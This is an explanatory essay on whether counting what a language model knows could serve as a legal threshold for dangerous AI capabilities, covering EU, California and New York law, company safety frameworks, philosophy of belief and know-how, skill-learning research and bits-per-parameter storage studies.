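# Can what an AI model knows be counted for dangerous-capability thresholds?

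## How capability thresholds work and what they ask of a measurement

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model's developer must take some action, such as adding safeguards, notifying a regulator or holding the model back from release. Governments and AI companies have adopted such thresholds since 2023, mostly out of concern that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or attack computer networks, or that it could escape its developer's control. Dangerous ability is hard to measure directly, so lawmakers and companies use a proxy, something easier to measure that they expect to rise and fall with that ability. One candidate is the amount a model knows. If knowledge came in units, a regulator could limit the number a model has on a dangerous subject, much as traffic law limits the alcohol in a driver's blood.

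### Language models and how they learn

Most of the models at issue are language models. A language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". To write a reply, the program picks a probable fragment, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The calculation passes through billions of adjustable numbers, the model's parameters. (Engineers and legislators also call them weights.)

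Training sets the model's parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each fragment of an enormous collection of text. The training software compares each prediction with what actually comes next and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Engineers don't enter facts such as the capital of France one by one. Whatever the model learns about France, grammar or chemistry is stored in the same set of numbers, with no index of what is there.

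A later stage, reinforcement learning, trains the model on tasks. The model attempts a mathematics problem or tries to repair a broken program, a grader scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This stage may add few facts and still make the model much better at using the ones it has, which suggests that a model's ability can improve much more than its knowledge does.

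Both stages require arithmetic, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single addition or multiplication, and the total across both stages is the model's training compute. The laws use figures of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A machine that performs a billion billion operations a second would need almost four months to reach 10^25 and more than three years to reach 10^26.

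### Four kinds of threshold

A risk threshold limits the harm itself, by its likelihood and severity. The clearest examples come from older industries, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The AI equivalent would cap how far a model may raise the chance that, say, criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Koessler and colleagues think this is the right thing to limit in principle, but that current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision.

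A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do rather than by the harm that might follow. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has had one since 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which pairs particular capabilities with particular safety measures. Usage varies slightly, with some practitioners including the safety measures in the definition of the threshold and others treating them as the response to crossing it.

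A threshold on hazardous knowledge would trigger a duty once a model showed too much knowledge of a dangerous subject, for instance by answering more than a set share of virology questions correctly. Pure examples are hard to find, and neither the EU's AI Act nor the California and New York statutes contain one. The closest legal example is a clause in a 2023 US executive order that set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Even that clause counted the arithmetic operations used in training, and the subject of the training data only determined which threshold applied.

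A compute threshold is based only on the amount of arithmetic used in training. The best-known example is the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Compute thresholds are convenient because a developer can forecast the figure before the model exists.

Koessler and colleagues propose using compute as a first filter to pick out models worth examining, capability thresholds to trigger safety measures, and risk thresholds to help decide where to set the capability thresholds. The scheme is sensible, but it relies mostly on capability, which has no agreed unit.

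Expert opinion is broadly similar. In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues put 98 statements to specialists for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a white paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and its partners. They invited 379 people, mostly from the expert network of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and 166 took part. Respondents generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. Some valued compute as easy to measure and verify, while others thought developers could game it or that it would soon stop working. But respondents widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk.

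The experts surveyed generally agreed that thresholds should be "verifiable", "enforceable", "future-proof" and "justified". The questionnaire also asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, but that was not among the points of general agreement. The survey is limited as evidence because its designers never asked whether thresholds are a good tool at all, and they concede that the questions may have nudged people towards assuming they are. The answers also predate both state laws.

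### The laws in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, attaches extra duties to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). The law also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

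*Recital 111*, one of the explanatory passages at the head of the EU law, gives the reasoning (again in the European Commission's edition). Under the recital, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the leading models of the day. This definition compares a model with other models and does not set a level of danger. The legislators also knew that compute was a proxy. They call it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", expect the compute threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve, and want benchmarks to supplement it.

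A model's provider can contest the result. *Article 52*, from the same European Commission source, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of showing this, and the argument must be about the model's risks, because the provider has already accepted that the model meets the condition.

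The Commission can also move the other way and designate a model that never crossed the line. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
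- its reach in the market, presumed high from 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end-users.

Parameter count and data size are the Act's closest measures of how much knowledge a model contains. Neither distinguishes a model with extensive knowledge of cookery from one with extensive knowledge of virology.

The Commission's AI Office took over enforcement of these rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Office's powers include evaluating models before release, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act and postponed the rules for certain high-risk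 systems, but the consolidated text shows no change to Article 51.

The original figure of 10^25 therefore stands. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), as updated in October 2026, records that the Commission had also not yet requested harmonised technical standards for general-purpose models. The timeline refers companies to a code of practice, which does not carry the same legal presumption of compliance as those standards would.

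President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first thresholds in the United States. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequences such as DNA or proteins. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

State law still uses the 10^26 figure. *California SB 53* (2025), as archived by AGORA, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than that number of operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The compute threshold only determines which developers are covered. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which the law leaves them to define.

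The statute does define catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One route to such an incident is "expert-level assistance" from the model to someone who is making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon. The legislators then excluded risk from information that a model outputs if that information is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from another source. (Another AI model does not count as such a source.)

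A raw count of what a model knows would include facts that the law excludes. It is also unclear how the exclusion applies when a model gathers a hundred scattered public facts, puts them in order and explains to a beginner where he went wrong. A court would have to decide whether that coaching is public "in a substantially similar form", and a list of the facts would not help it much.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law. The New York State Senate's text has the same 10^26 threshold, definition of catastrophic risk and exclusion for public information. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The measure a company chooses can therefore have legal consequences even though the state did not choose it. Governor Kathy Hochul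 signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's notice, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Federal law may yet displace both statutes. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not itself repeal any state law. Congress could override state laws, and members of both chambers have drafted bills to do so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft in the House by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft in the Senate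 that would also create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. To use that power, federal officials would need some way to tell which models are unsafe, so pre-emption would not solve the measurement problem.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

Because the state laws leave the thresholds to the companies, the companies' wording matters. The 2025 versions of the three best-known frameworks set similar thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic set its threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its "High" level at meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided, that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set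 its threshold at a model that gives actors with low to moderate resources enough uplift to add severe expected harm. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available tools.

All three thresholds concern how much more a person can do with the model than without it. That difference depends on who the person is and what other resources they have. None of the three companies described its threshold in terms of how much a model knows. For example, a model that can recite every bread recipe in print adds little for a cook who owns the books. A model with a tenth of the recipes may help that cook much more if it can work out from a photograph why the dough has not risen, but a count of recipes would rank it lower.

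Knowledge still matters in such a framework, since a model that knows nothing about a subject can hardly help with it. But knowledge is only one of the things a model needs to be helpful, so a model that knows more will not necessarily help more.

### Five demands on a legal measure

If a legislature wants to base a legal duty on a number, whether a count of facts, a test score or a total of operations, the number has to meet five requirements. Blood alcohol level, the comparison from traffic law, meets them reasonably well and serves as an example.

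1. It needs a defined unit. Two competent people who measure the same model should get the same figure because they agree on what they are counting. Grams of alcohol per litre of blood pass this test. So do arithmetic operations, at least on paper. "Expert-level assistance" has no unit at all.

2. It must allow comparison across models. The same figure should mean the same thing for a small model and a large one, or for two models trained mainly on different languages. The EU's definition makes this unavoidable, since it ranks each model against the most advanced ones.

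3. It needs a known link to harm. Crash statistics show roughly how much more dangerous a driver becomes as the alcohol level rises. Recital 111 has a similar standard in view when it asks for "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues rate capabilities as a better proxy for risk than compute, which they call very imperfect.

4. It must resist manipulation. A developer who profits from a low figure should not be able to lower the figure and leave the danger where it was. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed worried that companies would underestimate risks, whether on purpose or not. With a test there is a quiet way to do this, which is to try less hard. Elicitation, the effort made to bring out a model's best performance, affects the score, and the company usually controls the effort.

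5. A court or an outsider must be able to check the result. California's legislators wrote a version of this demand into SB 53. When the state's Department of Technology recommends updates to the definition of a frontier model, which it must do every year from 2027, it has to aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that parties other than the developer can verify.

The same passage of SB 53 favours definitions that let developers know early, if possible before training begins, whether the law will cover them. That is reasonable from a company's point of view, but it is in tension with the demand for a link to harm. A developer can plan its compute in advance, but it can't test what a model knows, or how much the model helps a beginner, until the model exists.

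## Whether knowledge divides into units that can be counted

A law that limited how much a model knows about a dangerous subject would need a total, and a total needs things to add. The argument that such a total could measure danger has four premises:

1. Knowledge consists of separate items.
2. A tester can detect each item without having to examine the others.
3. Experts can give each item a weight for how hazardous it is.
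4. The weights of the items a model has add up to the danger it poses.

In symbols, D = w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + … + wₙkₙ. Each k is 1 if the model has the item and 0 if it doesn't, each w is the item's hazard weight, and D is the danger. A legislature would then choose the largest D it would tolerate. The claim that the weights add up is the weakest, but the other claims also have problems, some of which philosophers found long before language models existed.

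### How many things does anyone know?

Someone who believes there are eight planets also believes there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on for every larger number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses this example to challenge a simple form of representationalism, the view that to believe something is to keep a record of it in the mind. If every belief had its own record, a person who believes there are eight planets would need infinitely many records.

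Representationalists usually reply that the mind stores only some beliefs as explicit records and that the rest are tacit. A person tacitly believes whatever she could quickly derive from her explicit beliefs, according to a test that goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

If tacit knowledge is whatever can be swiftly derived from what is stored, the mind has less to store, but the knowledge still can't be counted, because swiftness is a matter of degree. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, gives the example of the rule that a number is divisible by 3 if its digits add up to a multiple of 3. Anyone who knows the rule can quickly work out that 112 isn't divisible by 3, yet hardly anyone believed it before doing the sum. The same difficulty arises with language models, many of which can reason at length before they answer. The longer a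 tester lets a model reason, the more it can derive, so a count of its tacit knowledge would depend partly on how long the tester let it reason.

Perhaps the count should cover only explicit records, but it is hard to say which beliefs have them. Schwitzgebel imagines Cynthia, who knows that there are a few beers in her fridge. If the brand, price, number, location and five other details can each vary in ten ways, she has about a billion closely related beliefs. Recording even 1% of them would take ten million records, so nearly all must be tacit. She might have a record that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge and derive that there is beer, or she might have both records, or neither. Schwitzgebel doubts that any experiment could distinguish these cases. Response times, for instance, also depend on how long she takes to process the words.

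Representationalists need a line between explicit and tacit beliefs, so the counting problem doesn't depend on Schwitzgebel's rival account, on which believing something means being disposed to act and react in certain ways. He does, however, have a motive to make the problem look serious, because he favours that account.

An inspector can read every parameter of a model, which nobody can do with a brain, but that may not be enough to count what the model knows. Dennett also described a chess program that almost always tries to bring its queen out early, although the program contains no instruction to do so and nothing that quickly implies one. The habit emerges from many specific strategies working together. An inspector who listed the program's contents would therefore miss a habit that would be useful for its opponents to know about.

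### Skills in discrete pieces

Machine-learning research gives better support to the idea that knowledge comes in separate items. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud and colleagues proposed that for some kinds of prediction a network must learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, which they called quanta. They wanted to explain why models improve smoothly as they grow, even though particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. If a model learns a great many quanta, each of them suddenly, its average performance will still appear to improve smoothly.

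*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) breaks the hypothesis into three claims. Networks learn discrete computations, or quanta, that reduce their error. They learn the most useful quanta first. How often they use each quantum follows a power law, with the nth quantum used in proportion to 1/n^α for some fixed α.

Suppose α is 2, so the tenth quantum comes up a hundredth as often as the first. A model that has learned the first n quanta still makes errors wherever the text requires a later one. The combined frequency of these later quanta is roughly proportional to 1/n, so doubling the number learned roughly halves the remaining error. For any α above 1, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(α−1). It falls smoothly even though the model either has each quantum or lacks it.

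Michaud and colleagues showed this behaviour in an artificial dataset. They also developed a method for finding quanta in the internal structure of trained models and used it to list many skills in a small language model. They wrote that if the hypothesis is right, understanding a network reduces to enumerating its quanta. That comes close to the support a regulator would want for a counting rule. But they conceded that it might be simpler to treat the underlying improvement as smooth, with no quanta.

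Later researchers have kept the discrete skills but changed the account of how networks learn them. The original quanta model assumes that how long a network takes to learn a skill depends only on how often the skill comes up. With α at 2, learning twice as many skills takes four times as long, so error should fall faster with a network's size than with its training time. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu et al., 2025) found that the quanta model predicts the effect of size accurately but usually underestimates the effect of training time. In the paper's "Domino" model, networks learn skills one after another and the two effects are equal, which seems to fit published results better. When α is 1, both models wrongly predict that larger networks bring no improvement. Liu and colleagues needed another model, "Geometry", to get realistic figures in that case.

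Other evidence also suggests that learning happens in steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews work in which researchers broke down a language model's average error by groups of examples and found sudden drops that the average had hidden. It also cites a study in which models saved partway through training had learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

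The premise that knowledge comes in separate items may be roughly true of networks, or of some of what they learn, but this is of limited help to a regulator. Adding up skills works poorly when they depend on one another. The quanta hypothesis also ranks a skill by how much it helps to predict ordinary text, so a piece of knowledge that rarely comes up would rank near the bottom and barely affect the average error, even if a whole procedure depended on it.

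### Testing one item at a time

Even if the items exist, a tester still has to find out which ones a model has, and the philosophical doctrine of holism implies that nobody can do this one item at a time. Quine (1951) argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that statements about the world are tested against experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". When an observation conflicts with a statement, we can give up the statement, or keep it and change something else, if necessary by deciding that we hallucinated.

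Test questions have a similar weakness. If a model gives the wrong oven temperature for a loaf, it may lack the fact, but it may also have assumed a fan oven or made an error converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. The answer depends on several pieces of knowledge, so the tester has to assume the model has most of them to test one.

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher influenced by Quine, found the same circularity in interpreting speech. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, an interpreter can't work out what a speaker's words mean without knowing what the speaker believes, or what the speaker believes without knowing what the words mean. The interpreter must work out both together, and more than one interpretation will always fit the evidence.

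The encyclopedia's entry on belief gives a simpler case. Ani and Sanjay both say that salmon are fish, but Ani thinks that whales are fish too. Most people would say that they still share a belief about salmon. Now suppose Ani's views gradually change until she thinks that a fish is any animal on Earth in regular contact with Martians. She still says that salmon are fish, but it's no longer plausible that she believes what Sanjay believes, and there was no obvious point at which she stopped. The holist concludes that sharing a belief is a matter of degree. On that view, two models that both answer "yes" to "Are salmon fish?" shouldn't necessarily get the same score.

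Atomists think that the content of a belief doesn't depend in any general way on the beliefs around it. Jerry Fodor, the best-known atomist, compared beliefs to sentences on a chalkboard or objects in a box, any of which can be there regardless of what else is. Atomists also point out that Shakespeare and a modern doctor surely both believe that blood is red, although they disagree about almost everything else about it. Michael Dummett, another critic of Davidson, asked how a child could ever learn a language piece by piece if understanding any of it meant understanding all of it. These are good replies to the strongest forms of holism, and school examinations, which test knowledge one question at a time, do produce informative marks.

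Experiments can partly test the dispute for a neural network, because researchers can try to change one fact and see what else changes. They usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami", and adjust the model's parameters until it gives a new object. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, pointed out that such an edit should also change related facts. If Messi changes teams, his league and country of residence may change too, and an edit that moves Rome to France should also move the Colosseum there.

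Cohen and colleagues built a set of 5,000 edits, with questions about facts at most two steps away. One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother. A tester then checks that the model lists Prince as the brother's sibling, applies the edit when asked about Prince by his full name, and can name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince. The edit should not change who Prince's mother is or remove the sister he already had. Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five language models. The methods were good at changing the chosen fact but often failed to change the facts that followed from it, though larger models did better. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) adds that edited models generally do worse as more logical steps separate the question from the edit.

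*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) offers an explanation for why editing one fact in a model can change others. For any fact, researchers can calculate the direction of parameter change that would make the model more confident of it. Edits tend to spread from one fact to another when their directions are similar, even if the facts are logically unrelated or contradict each other. An edit can therefore strengthen both a claim and its negation, so the parameters don't seem to store facts separately, as a written list of sentences would.

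It is doubtful whether a model knows that Messi has moved if it names his new team but puts him in his old league. An evaluator who asked about his team would count the fact as present, while one who asked about his league would count it as absent. This weakens the support an atomist could still draw from the edited models, which took on a new fact without its consequences, as if the fact were a separate unit.

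The editing methods may partly explain why models fail to use edited facts. Cohen and colleagues got their best results by stating the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the model's parameters, although even these results left plenty of room for improvement. An edited fact may also have fewer connections to other facts than one learned in training, and current models are much stronger than those of 2023. Still, the experiments give a reason not to assume that a model that can state a fact can also use it.

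### Whether a convention is enough

A regulator might reply that measurement needs only a fixed convention. Statisticians track the cost of living by choosing a basket of goods and pricing it every month, without first discovering the true units of consumption. A regulator could likewise define an item as one question on an official list, and count it as known if the model answers correctly. In Davidson's analogy for interpretation, Celsius and Fahrenheit give the same object different numbers, and neither scale is wrong, because what matters is the overall pattern.

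The reply does supply a defined unit, which is the first thing a legal measure needs. Comparing models is harder, because two lists of questions may rank the same models differently, and there may be no way to convert scores on one list into scores on the other. Celsius and Fahrenheit, by contrast, always rank objects in the same order, and a simple formula converts one into the other.

Suppose one model answers 90% of questions about yeast and 50% of questions about ovens correctly, while another answers 60% and 90%. On a list with thirty yeast questions and ten oven questions, the first model gets 32 right and the second gets 27. On a list with ten yeast questions and thirty oven questions, the first gets 24 and the second gets 33. An official list would settle which result counts in law, but not which model is more useful to a baker.

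### Knowing how

The items so far have been facts, but baking bread also takes know-how, and philosophers disagree about whether know-how consists of knowing facts. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is different in kind from knowing that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his main arguments.

Ryle argued that knowing how to do something differs from knowing facts. Telling a stupid player a set of truths would never be enough to make him clever. Know-how also comes in degrees. A person can partly know how to bake, but it is odd to speak of partly knowing that Turin is in Italy. Ryle's most famous argument is a regress. If acting intelligently always required a person to consider a proposition first, then considering that proposition, which people can also do well or badly, would require considering another one before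 it, and so nobody could ever begin.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. On their view, someone who knows how to swim knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. They argued that the regress fails because people can use a proposition without deliberately considering it. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without deciding to think about it.

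Their account has an obvious problem. An instructor can point at someone in the pool and truthfully tell a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too," and the pupil can believe her but still not know how to swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that the pupil knows the right fact but does not represent it in a practical way. Critics find this obscure, and some suspect that it presupposes know-how. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it clearer by comparing practical representations to computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular system can carry out. On this view, someone who represents swimming practically has instructions that break it down into movements she is able to make.

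If Ryle is right, a regulator's list of propositions leaves out know-how. If Stanley and Williamson are right, every item of know-how is a proposition, but the list must also record whether the model knows it in a practical way, and it is hard to see how to check that except by giving the model the task. Pavese's comparison also raises the question of whether the count depends on the person the model is helping. "Knead until smooth" is one instruction for a baker, but a beginner who can't yet follow it may need twenty.

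### What nobody has written down

Researchers on weapons proliferation have met the same problem, which they discuss as tacit knowledge. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, whose 1995 study of tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design is a classic, define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *learning to build the bomb*). Explicit knowledge, by contrast, can pass between people through documents and computer files.

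According to a summary of the history in The Independent, the physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the hard part to be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

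Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has made a similar case about biological weapons, where written procedures also have to work in a new place with different equipment and people. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera describes some laboratory skill as muscle and sense memory, which people acquire from mentors and couldn't get by reading the whole internet.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments wrongly treat tacit knowledge as a requirement for biological weapons and so underestimate the risk. Their examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who built an explosive in 2011 after carrying out complex chemical syntheses without formal expertise, and past efforts to write down the steps of difficult work with viruses. In its own assessment, the Belfer Center, a research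 centre at Harvard, similarly expects language models and open-source biological tools to "substitute for previously tacit knowledge".

In the Norwegian case, one determined person managed without a mentor. The case doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and making an explosive is different from working with a virus. But Brent and McKelvey have found a real weakness in the older argument, which is already visible in MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition. Knowledge that nobody has written down may still be possible to write down. A baker may say only that the dough feels right, but if pressed she may add that it should spring back slowly when poked. A book can then print that advice, and a model can learn it. Trials with real novices are needed to find out how much laboratory skill could be written down in the same way.

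A count could overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. If much of the necessary skill can't be put into words, a model with a perfect score on the written items is less dangerous than it looks. But if models can put that skill into words, a list of questions compiled from published procedures will miss some of the most useful help they give.

### What one item is worth

To weight the items, experts would have to judge how hazardous each one is. They can make rough distinctions, such as rating an unpublished technique above the boiling point of water. But how much an item adds to the danger also depends on what else a person has. California's exclusion for public information crudely reflects this, since it leaves out facts that anyone could find elsewhere.

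How much a fact helps someone can depend on what else they know, so no single weight in a count is right for everyone. For example, if bread takes ten steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the loaf, learning the baking time lets someone who knows the other nine steps make bread, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to make dough.

The Shapley value is game theorists' standard way to share out credit in such cases. It is the average of what an item adds, taken over every order in which a person might collect the items. Each step of the recipe comes last in a tenth of the possible orders, and only the last step collected adds anything, so each step gets a weight of one tenth. These weights divide the credit for a finished loaf fairly, but they give nine steps a total value of 0.9, although nine steps produce no bread.

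### Nine steps out of ten

The final premise, that the weights add up to the danger, fails for the same reason. A model that always gets nine of the ten steps right but always gets the baking time wrong scores 90% on a test of the recipe, and anyone who relies on it alone fails every time. Another model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, also scores 90%, but its user succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

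Small changes in the score can also hide large changes in the result:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of a good loaf |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Moving from 80% to 90% on the test adds 24 percentage points to the chance of success. Moving from 90% to 99% adds more than twice as much. A legal limit at 90% would separate models whose total scores are close, but it would not identify the model that never knows the baking time.

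Now give both users a web search. Baking times are easy to find, so the person with the nine-step model looks up the missing one and succeeds every time. The other user doesn't know which step is wrong. If he checks one step at random, his chance rises only from 35% to 39%, which is 0.9^9. The model that looked harmless is now far more useful than the other, although neither model has changed and both still score 90%. (This assumes that the first user notices the gap. If the model confidently gives a wrong baking time, he may never search for the right one.)

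Repeated attempts help the other user more. With three independent tries, he has about a 72% chance of at least one good loaf. The person with the nine-step model and no search can bake for a year without success. Real models presumably make some errors that recur and some that don't, and an average score can't show the proportion of each.

Extra knowledge may also add nothing to a model's capability. A model that can describe five ways to knead dough has a higher count than a model that can describe one, but making a loaf takes only one method, so the other four don't raise the chance of a good loaf.

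A regulator could save the method by replacing the sum with a better formula, perhaps one that multiplies the chances for steps that are all necessary and allows for alternatives. This would work well for bread, but someone would have to know the whole procedure, which steps depend on which, and what the user can look up or already do. The regulator would then be estimating whether a person can complete a task with the model's help.

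A defender of the simple total could also argue that real models that know more tend to be more capable, so the total predicts danger well enough even though danger isn't a sum. That may be true of similarly built models, but it would stop being true if a developer deliberately removed the tenth step, or if further training taught a model to use its facts better without giving it new ones. Measuring knowledge in bits would avoid the need for a list of items, but the total would have the same problem with the missing step.

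## Counting in bits: storage capacity and pretraining loss

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It is the closest thing to a standard unit of knowledge, since any fact has a size in bits. Researchers use bits to measure two things. Storage capacity is the number of bits of fact a model's parameters can hold. Pretraining loss is the average number of bits a model still lacks when it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using loss to help set limits on real models.

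### What a fact costs

A simple fact can be written as a tuple of an entity, an attribute and a value, such as (Harvard, founding year, 1636). Suppose someone knows only that the year falls in a certain 500-year range and has no reason to favour any year in it. A good yes-or-no question ("Was it before 1750?") halves the range, and nine of them are enough to identify the year, because 2^9 is 512. The exact amount of information in the year is log₂ 500, or 8.97 bits. In general, a value that could be any of n equally likely possibilities contains log₂ n bits.

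The number of bits needed to specify a fact depends on what the person already knows. If she knows that Harvard was founded in the seventeenth century, only 100 years are possible, and specifying the right one takes 6.6 bits. So two testers will get the same figure only if they first agree on the range of possible answers, which is easy for years and hard for most other kinds of answer.

Bits also measure how hard a fact is to guess, which has little to do with how much it matters. Learning whether a cake contains nuts gives at most one bit of information, and learning the nine-digit batch number on its box gives about thirty, but the first fact matters more to someone with a nut allergy. A regulator who counted bits would still have to weight them by how dangerous the knowledge is.

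### Millions of invented people

How many bits fit into a model? Real text is a poor place to find out, because nobody knows how many facts Wikipedia contains or how far each can be guessed from the others. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got round this by inventing people. Their software drew each person's details at random and wrote them up as a short English biography. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. Because the draw was random, the size of each detail is known exactly:

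| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Total | about 212 trillion combinations | 47.6 |

The biographies also give the city where each person works. This is always the city of the employer's headquarters, so it adds nothing to the total, although a tester with a list of questions would probably count it as another fact.

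The number of bits a model has learned is calculated from its predictions. If a model gives the correct value a probability of p, it still lacks log₂(1/p) bits. A model with no information about Harvard's founding year gives 1636 a probability of 1 in 500, so it lacks all nine bits and has learned none. If it gives 1636 a probability of one half, it lacks one bit and has learned about eight. A model that gives most of its probability to a wrong year and only 1 in 5,000 to 1636 lacks 12.3 bits, so its count of learned bits is 9 − 12.3, or about −3.3.

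For N people, the total for the biographies is

N × log₂(N₀ / e^a) + N × log₂(S₀ / e^b)

where N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ is the number of combinations in the table, and a and b are the model's average losses on a name and on a person's details. (The e appears because engineers usually compute losses with natural logarithms.) A perfect model has b = 0 and gets the full 47.6 bits for each person. It can't foresee whose biography comes next, so the best it can do with names is to give each of the N people an equal chance. With ten million people, knowing which names are in use is worth log₂(160/10), or 4 bits each. Ten million biographies therefore contain about 516 million bits.

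Allen-Zhu and Li added up the loss only over the words that contain the facts. Averaging over every word would have included stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members", which give no information specific to Anya.

They then trained models with OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 design, ranging from 1 million to 500 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the fullest models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3, whatever its depth or width. A model learned its biographies almost perfectly if it had enough parameters to need only 1.8 bits in each. For the ten million people above, that takes about 290 million parameters.

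The figure of 2 is less of a constant than it first appears. Allen-Zhu and Li varied the conditions and found these effects:

| Condition | Effect on storage |
|---|---|
| Each fact comes up 100 times instead of 1,000 | falls to about 1 bit per parameter |
| The same, with the newer LLaMA or Mistral designs | up to 1.3 times lower again |
| Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training | almost none |
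| Rounding each parameter to 4 bits | falls to 0.7 bits per parameter |
| A "mixture of experts", which uses 8.8% of its parameters at a time | 1.3 times lower |
| Seven parts junk text to one part useful, with 100 exposures | 20 times lower for the useful facts |
| The same, with a label marking the useful text | 2 times lower |

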